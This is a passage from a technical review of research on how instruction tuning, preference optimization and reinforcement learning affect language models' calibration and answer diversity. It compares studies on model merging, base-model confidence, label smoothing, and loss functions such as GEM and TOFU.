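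*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) provides good evidence that lower accuracy is not what makes instruct models overconfident. It compares seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Accuracy rose in some pairs and fell in others, by three points at most, but ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 in the base models to 0.33–0.66 in the instruct models. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8% while ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

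On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no comparable gain in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B again changed less than the others. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and its accuracy improved by five points.

Proskurina and colleagues looked for a matching loss of variety in the models' explanations. They sampled five explanations for each question and measured how much the wording overlapped. The instruct models' explanations were more alike than the base models' in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, this held even when they kept only questions where both models chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length. But the link with confidence was inconsistent. Greater certainty came with more similar explanations on 78% of the CommonsenseQA questions for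 Mistral and on only 55% for Llama.

### Mixing the base and instruct weights

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to build a model partway between the two. Since a base model and its instruct version have the same architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and one can average them:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the instruct model. No training is involved. For their main results, Hu and colleagues used a version called SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

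$$\theta(\lambda) = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. When the angle is small, the formulas are nearly the same, and the two methods gave almost identical results in the experiments. The table shows SLERP on Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. ToxiGen tests for toxic output, and a higher score means safer output.

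| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At $\lambda = 0.4$ the merged model is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the instruct model's ECE. Hu and colleagues call such points a "sweet spot", which is true if MMLU-Pro is the only measure. But this model is a much worse assistant, because it follows only about half as many instructions as the instruct model. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it follows instructions almost as well as the instruct model, but it still has four-fifths of its ECE and loses most of the safety gain. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar tradeoff, but at $\lambda = 0.9$ its ECE is already almost as low as the base model's,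 and its IFEval score has dropped from 73% to 39%.

Merging also helped on SimBench, which tests how well models predict the distribution of a group's answers to a question. Although the base model was well calibrated on factual questions, it scored only 7.7, compared with 18.2 for the instruct model and 20.4 for the best merged model.

### Where the calibration went

In Gemma-3-12B, miscalibration grows fairly steadily with distance from the base model. ECE rises by about 0.045 for each 0.1 increase in $\lambda$ until the last, when it rises by 0.10. Hu and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that post-training moves a model into a narrow, high-confidence region of the loss and that merging moves it back towards a broader one. We cannot tell from merging whether the instruct model still has the information needed for calibration, because merging restores some of the base model's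 weights.

To repair the assistant's calibration, Kadavath and colleagues divided its logits by a temperature $T$ of 2.5, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the total to 1. A split of 94/3/3, for example, becomes about 66/17/17. They changed no weights and used the same temperature for every task. If that is enough to repair calibration, the assistant must still have been more confident where it was more often right, with all its probabilities pushed too far towards 0 and 1. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

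Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, left the instruct model to write the answer and used the base model to judge it. If the instruct model answers question $x$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives those tokens:

$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

($T$ is now the number of tokens.) For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 0.17 to 0.03. Across five datasets and three model families, ECE was on average 43% lower than with the best competing methods that also needed no correct answers.

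They also built a version that gives better evidence of what survives in the instruct model. They trained a linear map from the instruct model's final internal state to the base model's, without using any correct answers, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. The rest of the base model wasn't run at test time. On TriviaQA, this gave Llama an ECE of 0.04, nearly as good as using the whole base model. So most of the information behind the base model's confidence was still present in the instruct model, and a linear map could recover it.

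*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It describes extracting a direction in a base model's internal activity that corresponds to confidence. In all three model families tested, adding this direction to the instruct model's activity changed the confidence it stated. This shows that the direction still has an effect in the instruct model, but not that it still tracks whether the answer is right.

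Confidence from the base model is not always reliable. On three of Tan and colleagues' datasets, ECE stayed between 0.16 and 0.32 even with the full base model. Part of the reason may be that the method averages token probabilities. If a name has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.4 for the first and 0.98 for the second given the first, the average is 0.69, although the model gives the whole name a probability of only 0.39. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, across five Qwen3 models and five datasets, confidence from the base model did poorly compared with self-consistency, which measures how often the assistant repeats its own answer.

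### A study in which calibration sometimes improved

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, evaluated 41 models on identifying what a user wants, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They measured calibration on 500 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset, which has 60 possible labels. Calibration was worse after post-training in five of the eight base and instruct pairs and better in three. They concluded that post-training did not generally worsen calibration.

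Model family can't explain this, because the three pairs that improved all got worse in Hu and colleagues' tests. Proskurina and colleagues also tested two of these pairs. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each pair, with the base model first.

| Model | MMLU-Pro (Hu and colleagues) | MMLU, likelihoods (Proskurina and colleagues) | MASSIVE (Ganesh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
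| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.044 → 0.469 | not tested | 0.220 → 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.063 → 0.451 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.173 → 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 → 0.191 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.396 → 0.329 |

The base models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tests but, surprisingly, not on MASSIVE, so fine-tuning had room to improve calibration there. Prompting is one possible reason, since Ganesh and colleagues gave no solved examples and a base model might not have understood the format. But Hu and colleagues gave no solved examples on GPQA either, and fine-tuning made all three models' calibration worse on that test.

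The task may matter more, since on MASSIVE the models wrote out their answer instead of choosing a letter. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found calibration worse on many measures after instruction tuning, but also found signs that some measures improve when the answer isn't limited to a few options. However, Tan and colleagues found instruct models worse calibrated on TriviaQA, where answers are also free-form, so free-form answers alone are not enough to reverse the result.

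That leaves the measure of confidence, which is probably the main cause. Ganesh and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the label the model wrote. Suppose a base model assigns a 90% probability to a request being an alarm query but splits it equally between two ways of writing the label. Its measured confidence is then 45%. Post-training that teaches it to write labels in one way would raise the measured confidence towards 90%, and the ECE would improve without any change in how well the model classifies requests.

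The figures for Llama-3.1-8B partly support this explanation. The base model was right 68.8% of the time, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.312. Its ECE was 0.396, so it was underconfident on at least some answers. To test the explanation properly, one could compute each model's probability for all 60 labels, combine different spellings of the same label, and recalculate ECE.

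The five-to-three count is also fragile. Llama-3.2-1B counts as worse because of a difference of 0.02, which is small for 500 requests, and Ganesh and colleagues give two different accuracies for another of the instruct models, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their result is still a useful warning to anyone who measures confidence by the probability of a whole written answer, because post-training can move calibration on that measure in either direction. But it is weak evidence against the other studies' finding that post-training damaged calibration on multiple-choice questions.

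### What these pairs cannot show

Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean all alignment-related post-training, and the term should be read the same way in the other comparisons of released pairs. Published explanations trace overconfidence to different stages. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point to instruction tuning and synthetic data, while Leng and colleagues (2025) point to reward models that score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame preference optimization for teaching models to ignore alternative answers that may be correct. A rise in ECE from a base model to a finished assistant is consistent with all of these explanations.

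Like Nakkiran and colleagues, Tan and colleagues tested intermediate versions. They plotted OLMo 2's calibration after different post-training stages and found it worse than the base model's each time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) similarly compares a Llama-3.1-8B base model with versions trained by SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning.

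The studies also test many of the same models. Sanz-Guerrero, Hu, Tan, Proskurina and Ganesh, each with colleagues, all include Llama 3.1 8B, and most of the other pairs are Qwen or Gemma models. Their agreement on multiple-choice questions therefore reflects the training methods of a few developers. Those methods differ in the instruction data, the number of passes over it and the later training, among other things, so comparing the pairs can show that Gemma's calibration worsened more than Llama's but not which difference was responsible.

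## Training runs that isolate the effect on confidence

Researchers can isolate the effect of SFT by running it themselves and measuring calibration before any later training stage. Their results appear to conflict. Some studies find that SFT makes models overconfident, while others find that it improves calibration and attribute overconfidence to preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting models and in the answers used for training.

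### SFT on general instructions

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, make the most direct case that SFT affects a model's confidence. They tuned three pretrained models on each of three instruction datasets: Alpaca, OpenHermes and a mixture from the Tulu 3 project. They then tested the tuned models, without any preference optimization, on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt.

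They report that SFT on the Tulu 3 data significantly worsened calibration on MMLU. They show the base models' calibration only in plots, so their table gives the error after SFT but not the increase. In the MMLU figures below, the number before the arrow is for ordinary SFT and the number after it is for SFT with label smoothing, the remedy they propose.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
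|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

The instruction data affect calibration. With ordinary SFT, LLaMA3-8B's ECE was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after OpenHermes. The harm can also be small, since the same model's ECE was 0.050 after the Tulu 3 mixture, slightly below the average for Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' base models. But Gemma2-2B's ECE was about 0.34 whatever the data, so something else must explain most of it, perhaps the model's design or the learning rate, which Huang and colleagues tuned separately for each model.

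To explain how the mismatch between instruction data and test questions does harm, they use a theorem by Oh and colleagues (2024), which bounds the calibration error on new data by the error on the training data plus several other terms. One of these is

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $d$ is the number of internal features the model's final layer uses and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. It is small when some features nearly duplicate others. With two normalized features and a correlation of $r$ between them, $\sigma_{\min}$ is $1-r$, so the term is 2 when they are uncorrelated and 20 when the correlation is 0.9. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which would loosen the bound.

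This is a plausible mechanism, but the theorem doesn't add much support. With normalized features, the term is at least $d$, which is in the thousands for a language model, while the squared error it is supposed to limit can't exceed 2. The term is therefore too large to restrict the error, and it can rise without the error rising.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share $\beta$ of the target probability that ordinary SFT puts on the token in the data and spreads it evenly over all $K$ options:

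$$Q_k = (1-\beta)\,\delta_k + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $\delta_k$ is 1 for the option in the data and 0 otherwise. With three options and $\beta = 0.1$, the option in the data gets 0.9 + 0.033, or about 0.933, and the other two get about 0.033 each. Repeating an example therefore raises its answer's probability only as far as 93.3%, and above that the push reverses.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a model whose favourite answer is right 60% of the time.

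| Answers in the instruction data | Best fit, ordinary SFT (%) | Best fit, smoothing of 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the model's favourite | 100 / 0 / 0 | 93 / 3 / 3 |
| Sampled in the proportions 60/25/15 | 60 / 25 / 15 | 57 / 26 / 17 |

Smoothing lowers the model's confidence in all answers, without using any information about which are right, so it helps if confidence was too high to begin with. When the data make the model overconfident by 40 points, smoothing removes only about 7 of them, and it makes a model that the data would have left calibrated underconfident by almost 3 points.

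In a real model the options are the whole vocabulary. Gemma2-2B has about 256,000 tokens, so smoothing gives each wrong token, including the other answer letters, a target of only around 0.0000004. But with these targets, the gap between the right token's logit and any other stops growing at about 14.7, whereas ordinary SFT sets no limit. Huang and colleagues prove that smoothing acts approximately as a penalty on such gaps. Only an experiment can show whether this improves calibration on exam questions.

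Label smoothing lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. (The HellaSwag results after fine-tuning on Alpaca are identical for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B, so one set is probably a copying error.) Smoothing helped less in Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than in the 8-billion one. The researchers attribute this to a minimum entropy that rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls with the width of the model's internal vectors. A narrow model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct.

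Gemma2-2B should therefore have been one of the safer models, but it was the most overconfident. Huang and colleagues point to the cap on its logits. By their theorem, though, smaller logits raise the minimum entropy, so the cap should have made overconfidence harder.

Their account also predicts poor calibration in languages that the instruction data leave out. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* tests this on two benchmarks, covering 29 and 42 languages. SFT on data in high-resource languages, which have plenty of text available, could significantly raise confidence in low-resource languages too. Accuracy in those languages improved marginally or not at all, so calibration got worse. Label smoothing reduced the problem without any instruction data in the low-resource languages. The result extends the finding well beyond English, but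 it isn't an independent replication, because Huang, Lu and Zeng are also this paper's first three authors.

### SFT against reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one by SFT, one by DPO and one by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. They used the same data for all three, taken from seven benchmark tasks that included commonsense questions, news classification, trivia and grade-school maths. Each run lasted 1,600 steps, which for SFT is about one and a half passes over 35,000 examples.

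For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the chosen label's share of the total probability of all valid labels. For maths and trivia, they let the model answer, asked it whether the answer was correct, and measured confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The training data included such yes-or-no questions about both correct and incorrect answers.

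The objectives reward different behaviour on such a question. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model says "yes" with probability $q$. If it earns 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore favours certainty as soon as the chance of being right passes 50%, while the SFT loss is still lowest at the actual chance, $q = 0.7$.

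The trivia results fit this closely. Xie, Liu and Yao sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, average confidence was 1% in a group where 44% of the answers were right, and 96% in the next group, where 67% were right. After SFT, average confidence in the corresponding groups was 46%, with 44% of the answers right, and 64%, with 64% right.

Average ECE across the seven tasks was 0.163 before the new training, 0.034 after SFT, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after GRPO. DPO and GRPO both lowered ECE, mostly because accuracy improved, although the abstract claims that they degraded the reliability of confidence. On average, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.806 to 0.785 after DPO, rose to 0.879 after SFT and barely changed after GRPO. DPO's training data for maths and trivia was also poor, because the rejected answer in each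 pair was an empty string.

SFT showed this advantage on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident before the experiment began. Xie, Liu and Yao present SFT partly as a way to repair such models, and their experiment supports that use. However, it can't show what SFT does to a well-calibrated base model.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, the Amazon study mentioned earlier, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on just 500 examples per task. SFT taught the model to give the correct option immediately. GRPO let it reason first and rewarded a correct final option. They trained on CommonsenseQA and an OpenAI content-moderation dataset, and also tested each model on a related dataset it hadn't trained on. These are the ECE figures for the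 4-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Trained on it? | Start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| OpenBookQA | No | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Yes | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| XSTest | No | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.122 |

SFT gave the lowest ECE of the three for every model on every test. GRPO was usually more accurate, by about three points on average. Yaldiz and colleagues call the starting model "base", but it was already extremely overconfident and could reason before answering, so it had probably been post-trained.

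Reasoning is a serious confounder in this comparison. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the starting models, the models gave their final option a probability above 99% in at least 94% of the samples. They then replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that led to a different option. The models switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it almost all of the probability. So the probability of the final token mainly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is only weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

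The SFT models had no reasoning to copy an answer from, so part of their advantage may come from answering immediately rather than from SFT. To separate the two, one could test the starting model without reasoning or run SFT on answers that include reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed how they trained the final token within GRPO. If the answer was right, the target was the usual 1. If it was wrong, the target was spread evenly over the options. Unlike label smoothing, this lowers the target only for mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter model still reasoned before answering, and its ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.129 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.067 to 0.019 on OpenBookQA, which is better than SFT.

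### Preference optimization as the cause

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to preference optimization. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would give the preferred answer 70% of the pair's combined probability. Training on preferences often pushes that share much higher, which researchers call preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same thing happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer letter, whether or not it is correct.

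The researchers plot expected calibration error (ECE) for the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B after pretraining, SFT and DPO. For the other three models, from the Vicuna, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, they started with the finished assistants. They chose all four models because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B assistant because its calibration was decent. Meta's assistant had also gone through preference training, so this sample can't show how often preference optimization harms calibration.

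Vicuna may even be evidence against them. Their main text says its developers aligned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. If the appendix is right, Vicuna had only SFT, and its ECE was still 0.142. It would then show that SFT on a teacher model's answers can do harm, though we can't tell how much of the error SFT added without the base model's ECE.

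Their remedy is more SFT, this time on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained each assistant for five epochs and tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets. The Tulu model's ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.024, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 64%. On ARC-Challenge, a science test they hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069. The other three models also improved on both tests.

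The result depended on which tokens they included in the loss. When they trained on the question as well as the answer letter, the Tulu model's accuracy reached 90%, but its ECE was 0.088. They explain the difference by a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of 0. Better calibration requires giving up accuracy only when the model is above that threshold. This follows from how they define the threshold, and they leave open how to calculate it for a real model. When they added a penalty for miscalibration, the same method raised accuracy by 21 points on held-out questions from the training datasets but by only 2 points on ARC-Challenge.

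### Whether confidence still ranks answers correctly

Confidence scores can also help decide which answers a person should check. For this, better answers need to get higher scores, but the scores don't need to equal accuracy. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tests whether scores follow this order before and after SFT on translation, reading comprehension or maths, using six models and 12 ways of scoring confidence.

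The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one discards answers starting with the least confident and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A PRR of 1 means the confidence score ranks answers as well as their true quality would, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so if SFT raised a model's confidence in three answers from 50%, 60% and 70% to 90%, 95% and 99%, PRR would not change, although ECE could become much worse.

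Compared with the untuned model, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations and rose in 104, with 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises statistically significant. This comparison is difficult to interpret because an untuned model may not be attempting the task at all. Comparing the first epoch with the last avoids this problem. PRR fell in 110 cases between those epochs, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. From one epoch to the next, PRR fell by as much as 0.29.

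The even split may also be partly an artefact. For BART, a small older model, PRR on reading comprehension changed by +0.626 when the score was average token probability and by −0.638 when it was average token entropy. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so it should be reversed before being used as a confidence score. Changes of similar size and opposite sign recur across models and tasks, which suggests that the study did not reverse it. If so, the study would count one real improvement as both a rise and a fall. The study is still a good reason to recheck a confidence score after tuning, but its totals are weak evidence that SFT is as likely to harm the ranking as to help it.

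### Why the studies disagree about ECE

The studies that favour SFT all began with models that were already overconfident:

| Study | Starting models | Answers used in SFT | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pretrained | Responses to general instructions | Plotted only | 0.04–0.35 |
| Xie, Liu and Yao | After reinforcement learning | Correct answers for the test tasks | 0.16 | 0.03 |
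| Yaldiz and colleagues | Already overconfident | Correct options | 0.17–0.30 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Finished assistants | Correct options | 0.14–0.20 | 0.02–0.07 |

(The figures are for MMLU in the top row, the average of seven tasks in the next, CommonsenseQA for Yaldiz and colleagues, and the mixed multiple-choice test for Xiao and colleagues.)

These results are compatible because the effect of SFT depends on the data. When each question has one verified answer, the SFT loss penalizes a model for being confidently wrong, so it should reduce overconfidence. When the data are open instructions, most of the training tokens belong to one acceptable response among many, and the loss doesn't compare the model's confidence on exam questions with its accuracy, so SFT can cause overconfidence. Reinforcement learning and DPO lack the SFT loss's penalty for confident errors, even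 when the data contain the right answers.

The choice of test data fits the same pattern. The studies that favour SFT tested models on the tasks the models were trained on, or on tasks in a similar format, while Huang and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on exams. But distance from the training data doesn't predict calibration error on its own. In Yaldiz and colleagues' study, the SFT models had higher ECE on the unfamiliar moderation test than on the familiar one, but lower ECE on the unfamiliar commonsense test, which was easier than the familiar one.

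Xiao and colleagues greatly reduced ECE even though they trained for five epochs. Their low learning rate and small set of added weights may have limited memorization. None of the four studies reports ECE after each epoch, so the prediction that repeated passes over the data increase overconfidence remains untested on this measure.

The results on label smoothing are harder to reconcile. It worked in every comparison by Huang and colleagues, but when Xiao and colleagues used it as a baseline on the Tulu model, it lowered ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190. Their own SFT, without smoothing, reached 0.024. Xiao and colleagues define smoothing slightly differently, spreading the remaining probability over only the wrong options, but that change is far too small to explain why the two groups' results differ.

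It is also unclear how much of a typical assistant's overconfidence comes from SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues found an SFT checkpoint better calibrated than its DPO successor, and Tan and colleagues found OLMo 2 worse calibrated than its base model after every stage they tested. Both results are consistent with SFT worsening calibration and preference optimization worsening it further. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a base model on chat responses and another on verified answers, apply the same preference optimization to both, and measure ECE on the same questions after each stage.

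## Training runs that measure the variety of answers

The training pressure that makes a model overconfident should also make its answers more alike. Researchers test this by sampling many answers to the same prompt before and after SFT. The loss of variety they measure depends on what they count as a different answer.

### What counts as a different answer

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) lists ten responses from a fine-tuned Mistral model to a request for a funny joke. Three are the same joke about atoms, and four are the same joke about a chicken going to a séance. The séance joke appears in three forms: one has "Q:" and "A:" labels, and another ends with a full stop instead of an exclamation mark. A program that looks for identical strings would count this one joke as three different answers.

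Four measures recur in this research:

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | The share of short word sequences within a response that are not repeats | A model that gives the same answer every time can still score well |
| Self-BLEU | The overlap in words and phrases between responses to the same prompt, from 0 to 100, where higher means more alike | Paraphrases of one idea look varied |
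| Embedding distance | A second model turns each response into a vector, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors | Opposite claims about one topic may lie close together |
| Distinct valid answers | The number of different answers among those that satisfy the prompt | It depends on the rules for "valid" and "different" |

Suppose a model gives three answers about a car ban: "The city should ban cars", "The city should keep cars" and "Vehicles have no place downtown". The first two disagree even though they share half their word pairs, while the first and third agree without having any words in common. SFT could therefore reduce variety in wording without reducing variety in opinion, or the reverse. For example, if a model learns to open every answer with the same polite phrase, its Self-BLEU, which measures how much its answers overlap in wording, rises even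 though the answers contain as many ideas as before.

### GEM, a loss that protects the alternatives

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues compared a base model with two fine-tuned versions of it. They trained one with cross-entropy, the ordinary SFT loss, and the other with their alternative, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization).

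Cross-entropy lowers each alternative's logit in proportion to its probability $p_k$. GEM uses a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to decide how much each token loses:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives cross-entropy, but Li and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$. The table shows this calculation for one of their examples, in which the data contain the third of four tokens.

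| Token | Probability | Push, cross-entropy | Push, GEM with β = 0.7 | Push, GEM with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 3 (in the data) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0 |

GEM lowers the most likely rival token more than cross-entropy does and the unlikely tokens less, so the model keeps more of the alternatives it learned in pretraining. Its push toward the token in the data also fades sooner. When that token has 90% probability and one rival has the other 10%, cross-entropy still pushes by 0.10 and GEM by only 0.04.

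But GEM with $\beta = 0.7$ only slows the collapse. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that its gradient is the gradient of cross-entropy applied to the sharpened distribution, so if the data always contain the same answer, the optimum is still 100% on that answer. GEM also flattens proportions that were already right. By Li and colleagues' formula for its optimum, data in the proportions 60/25/15 would lead the model to 52/28/20, which is more varied but gives the most common answer too little probability.

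Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with answers from GPT-4 and other models. They then sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions. In this table, a higher number always means more varied answers.

| Model | Distinct n-grams | 100 minus Self-BLEU | Embedding distance (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with five examples in the prompt | 23.3 | 73.6 | 14.2 |
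| Ordinary SFT | 22.5 | 71.1 | 13.9 |
| GEM | 25.8 | 75.4 | 15.4 |

Li and colleagues say that ordinary SFT significantly reduces diversity, but these differences are small and have no error bars. They note that the five examples may have narrowed the base model's output a little. If so, the true loss of diversity is larger.

There is better evidence that GEM's extra variety is useful. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the GEM model and the ordinary SFT model each solved about 33% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, the GEM model solved 82.5% and the ordinary model 75.5%, so the added variety must have included working programs.

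Variety can also be worthless. When Li and colleagues added a plain entropy reward to the cross-entropy loss, the model began inserting fragments of foreign words and code into an answer about Atlantis. The reward had raised the probability of thousands of tokens that made no sense there.

### Two proposed causes

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to what they call ignorance and to forgetting. In ignorance, a model trained on a small dataset learns the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones. In forgetting, the new training narrows the range of continuations the model learned in pretraining. Suppose 90 of 100 stories in the instruction data end happily and ten end sadly. A model shows ignorance if it stops writing sad endings, and forgetting if it also stops writing ambiguous endings, which were common in pretraining but absent from the instruction data.

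Against forgetting they use GEM. Against ignorance they use focal loss, which comes from computer vision and reduces the weight of examples the model already predicts well. Their own loss, TOFU (tempered focal), multiplies GEM's gradient by the focal weight

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token in the data. With their setting of $\gamma = 3$, the weight is 1.29 for a token at 10%, 0.38 at 50% and only 0.004 at 90%. Training almost stops pushing once the model is fairly confident.

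The researchers fine-tuned six models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers, and sampled ten responses per prompt. The table shows results on 129 short everyday prompts for the three models that had only been pretrained before this fine-tuning. It gives Self-BLEU, with a quality score from 0 to 5 in brackets. A Llama model scored the responses for coherence, consistency and fluency.

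| Model | Base | Ordinary SFT | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 (3.8) | 44.5 (4.2) | 27.7 (4.1) | 21.2 (4.0) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 (3.8) | 45.0 (4.3) | 27.0 (4.1) | 21.3 (4.1) |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 (2.6) | 35.9 (3.8) | 17.6 (3.5) | 16.1 (3.5) |

Ordinary SFT more than tripled Self-BLEU in all three and roughly doubled it on a second test, in which the models wrote endings for short stories. The only exception among the six models was Qwen-3-8B on the stories. Its starting checkpoint had apparently already had some post-training and kept producing step-by-step reasoning.

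These falls in variety are far larger than those Li and colleagues reported. Klypa and Cherednichenko repeated their tests with UltraFeedback, and Self-BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B still rose from 12.2 to 42.8, so the instruction data do not explain the difference. The prompts and response lengths differed between the studies, so it is safer to compare Self-BLEU scores within a study than across studies.

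The evidence for the two causes is weaker than the evidence for the effect. GEM and focal loss both increased variety, which Klypa and Cherednichenko take as support for both causes. But both losses train the model less strongly once it is confident, and that alone would keep its distribution wider whether the missing answers were rare in the instruction data or came only from pretraining. An experiment could separate the causes by marking some answers that appear rarely in the instruction data and others that appear only in the pretraining corpus, then counting how often the model produces each kind.

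### Did SFT mostly remove errors?

Base models go off topic and sometimes produce gibberish. A model that stops doing this will give less varied output without losing anything useful. If most of the lost variety is of this kind, the drops in variety shown in the table are an improvement. The rising quality scores are consistent with that, particularly for Pythia.

The UltraFeedback runs are the best evidence in Klypa and Cherednichenko's data against the objection that SFT reduces variety mainly by removing bad text. On the short prompts, ordinary SFT raised Self-BLEU, which is higher when answers are less varied, from 12.7 to 45.1 for Mistral and from 13.9 to 43.9 for OLMo. Both models' quality scores stayed at 3.8, though they should have risen if SFT had mainly removed bad text. The story test also counts against the objection, because TOFU improved Mistral's quality score from 3.9 to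 4.6 while keeping its Self-BLEU at 12.7, close to the base model's 11.4.

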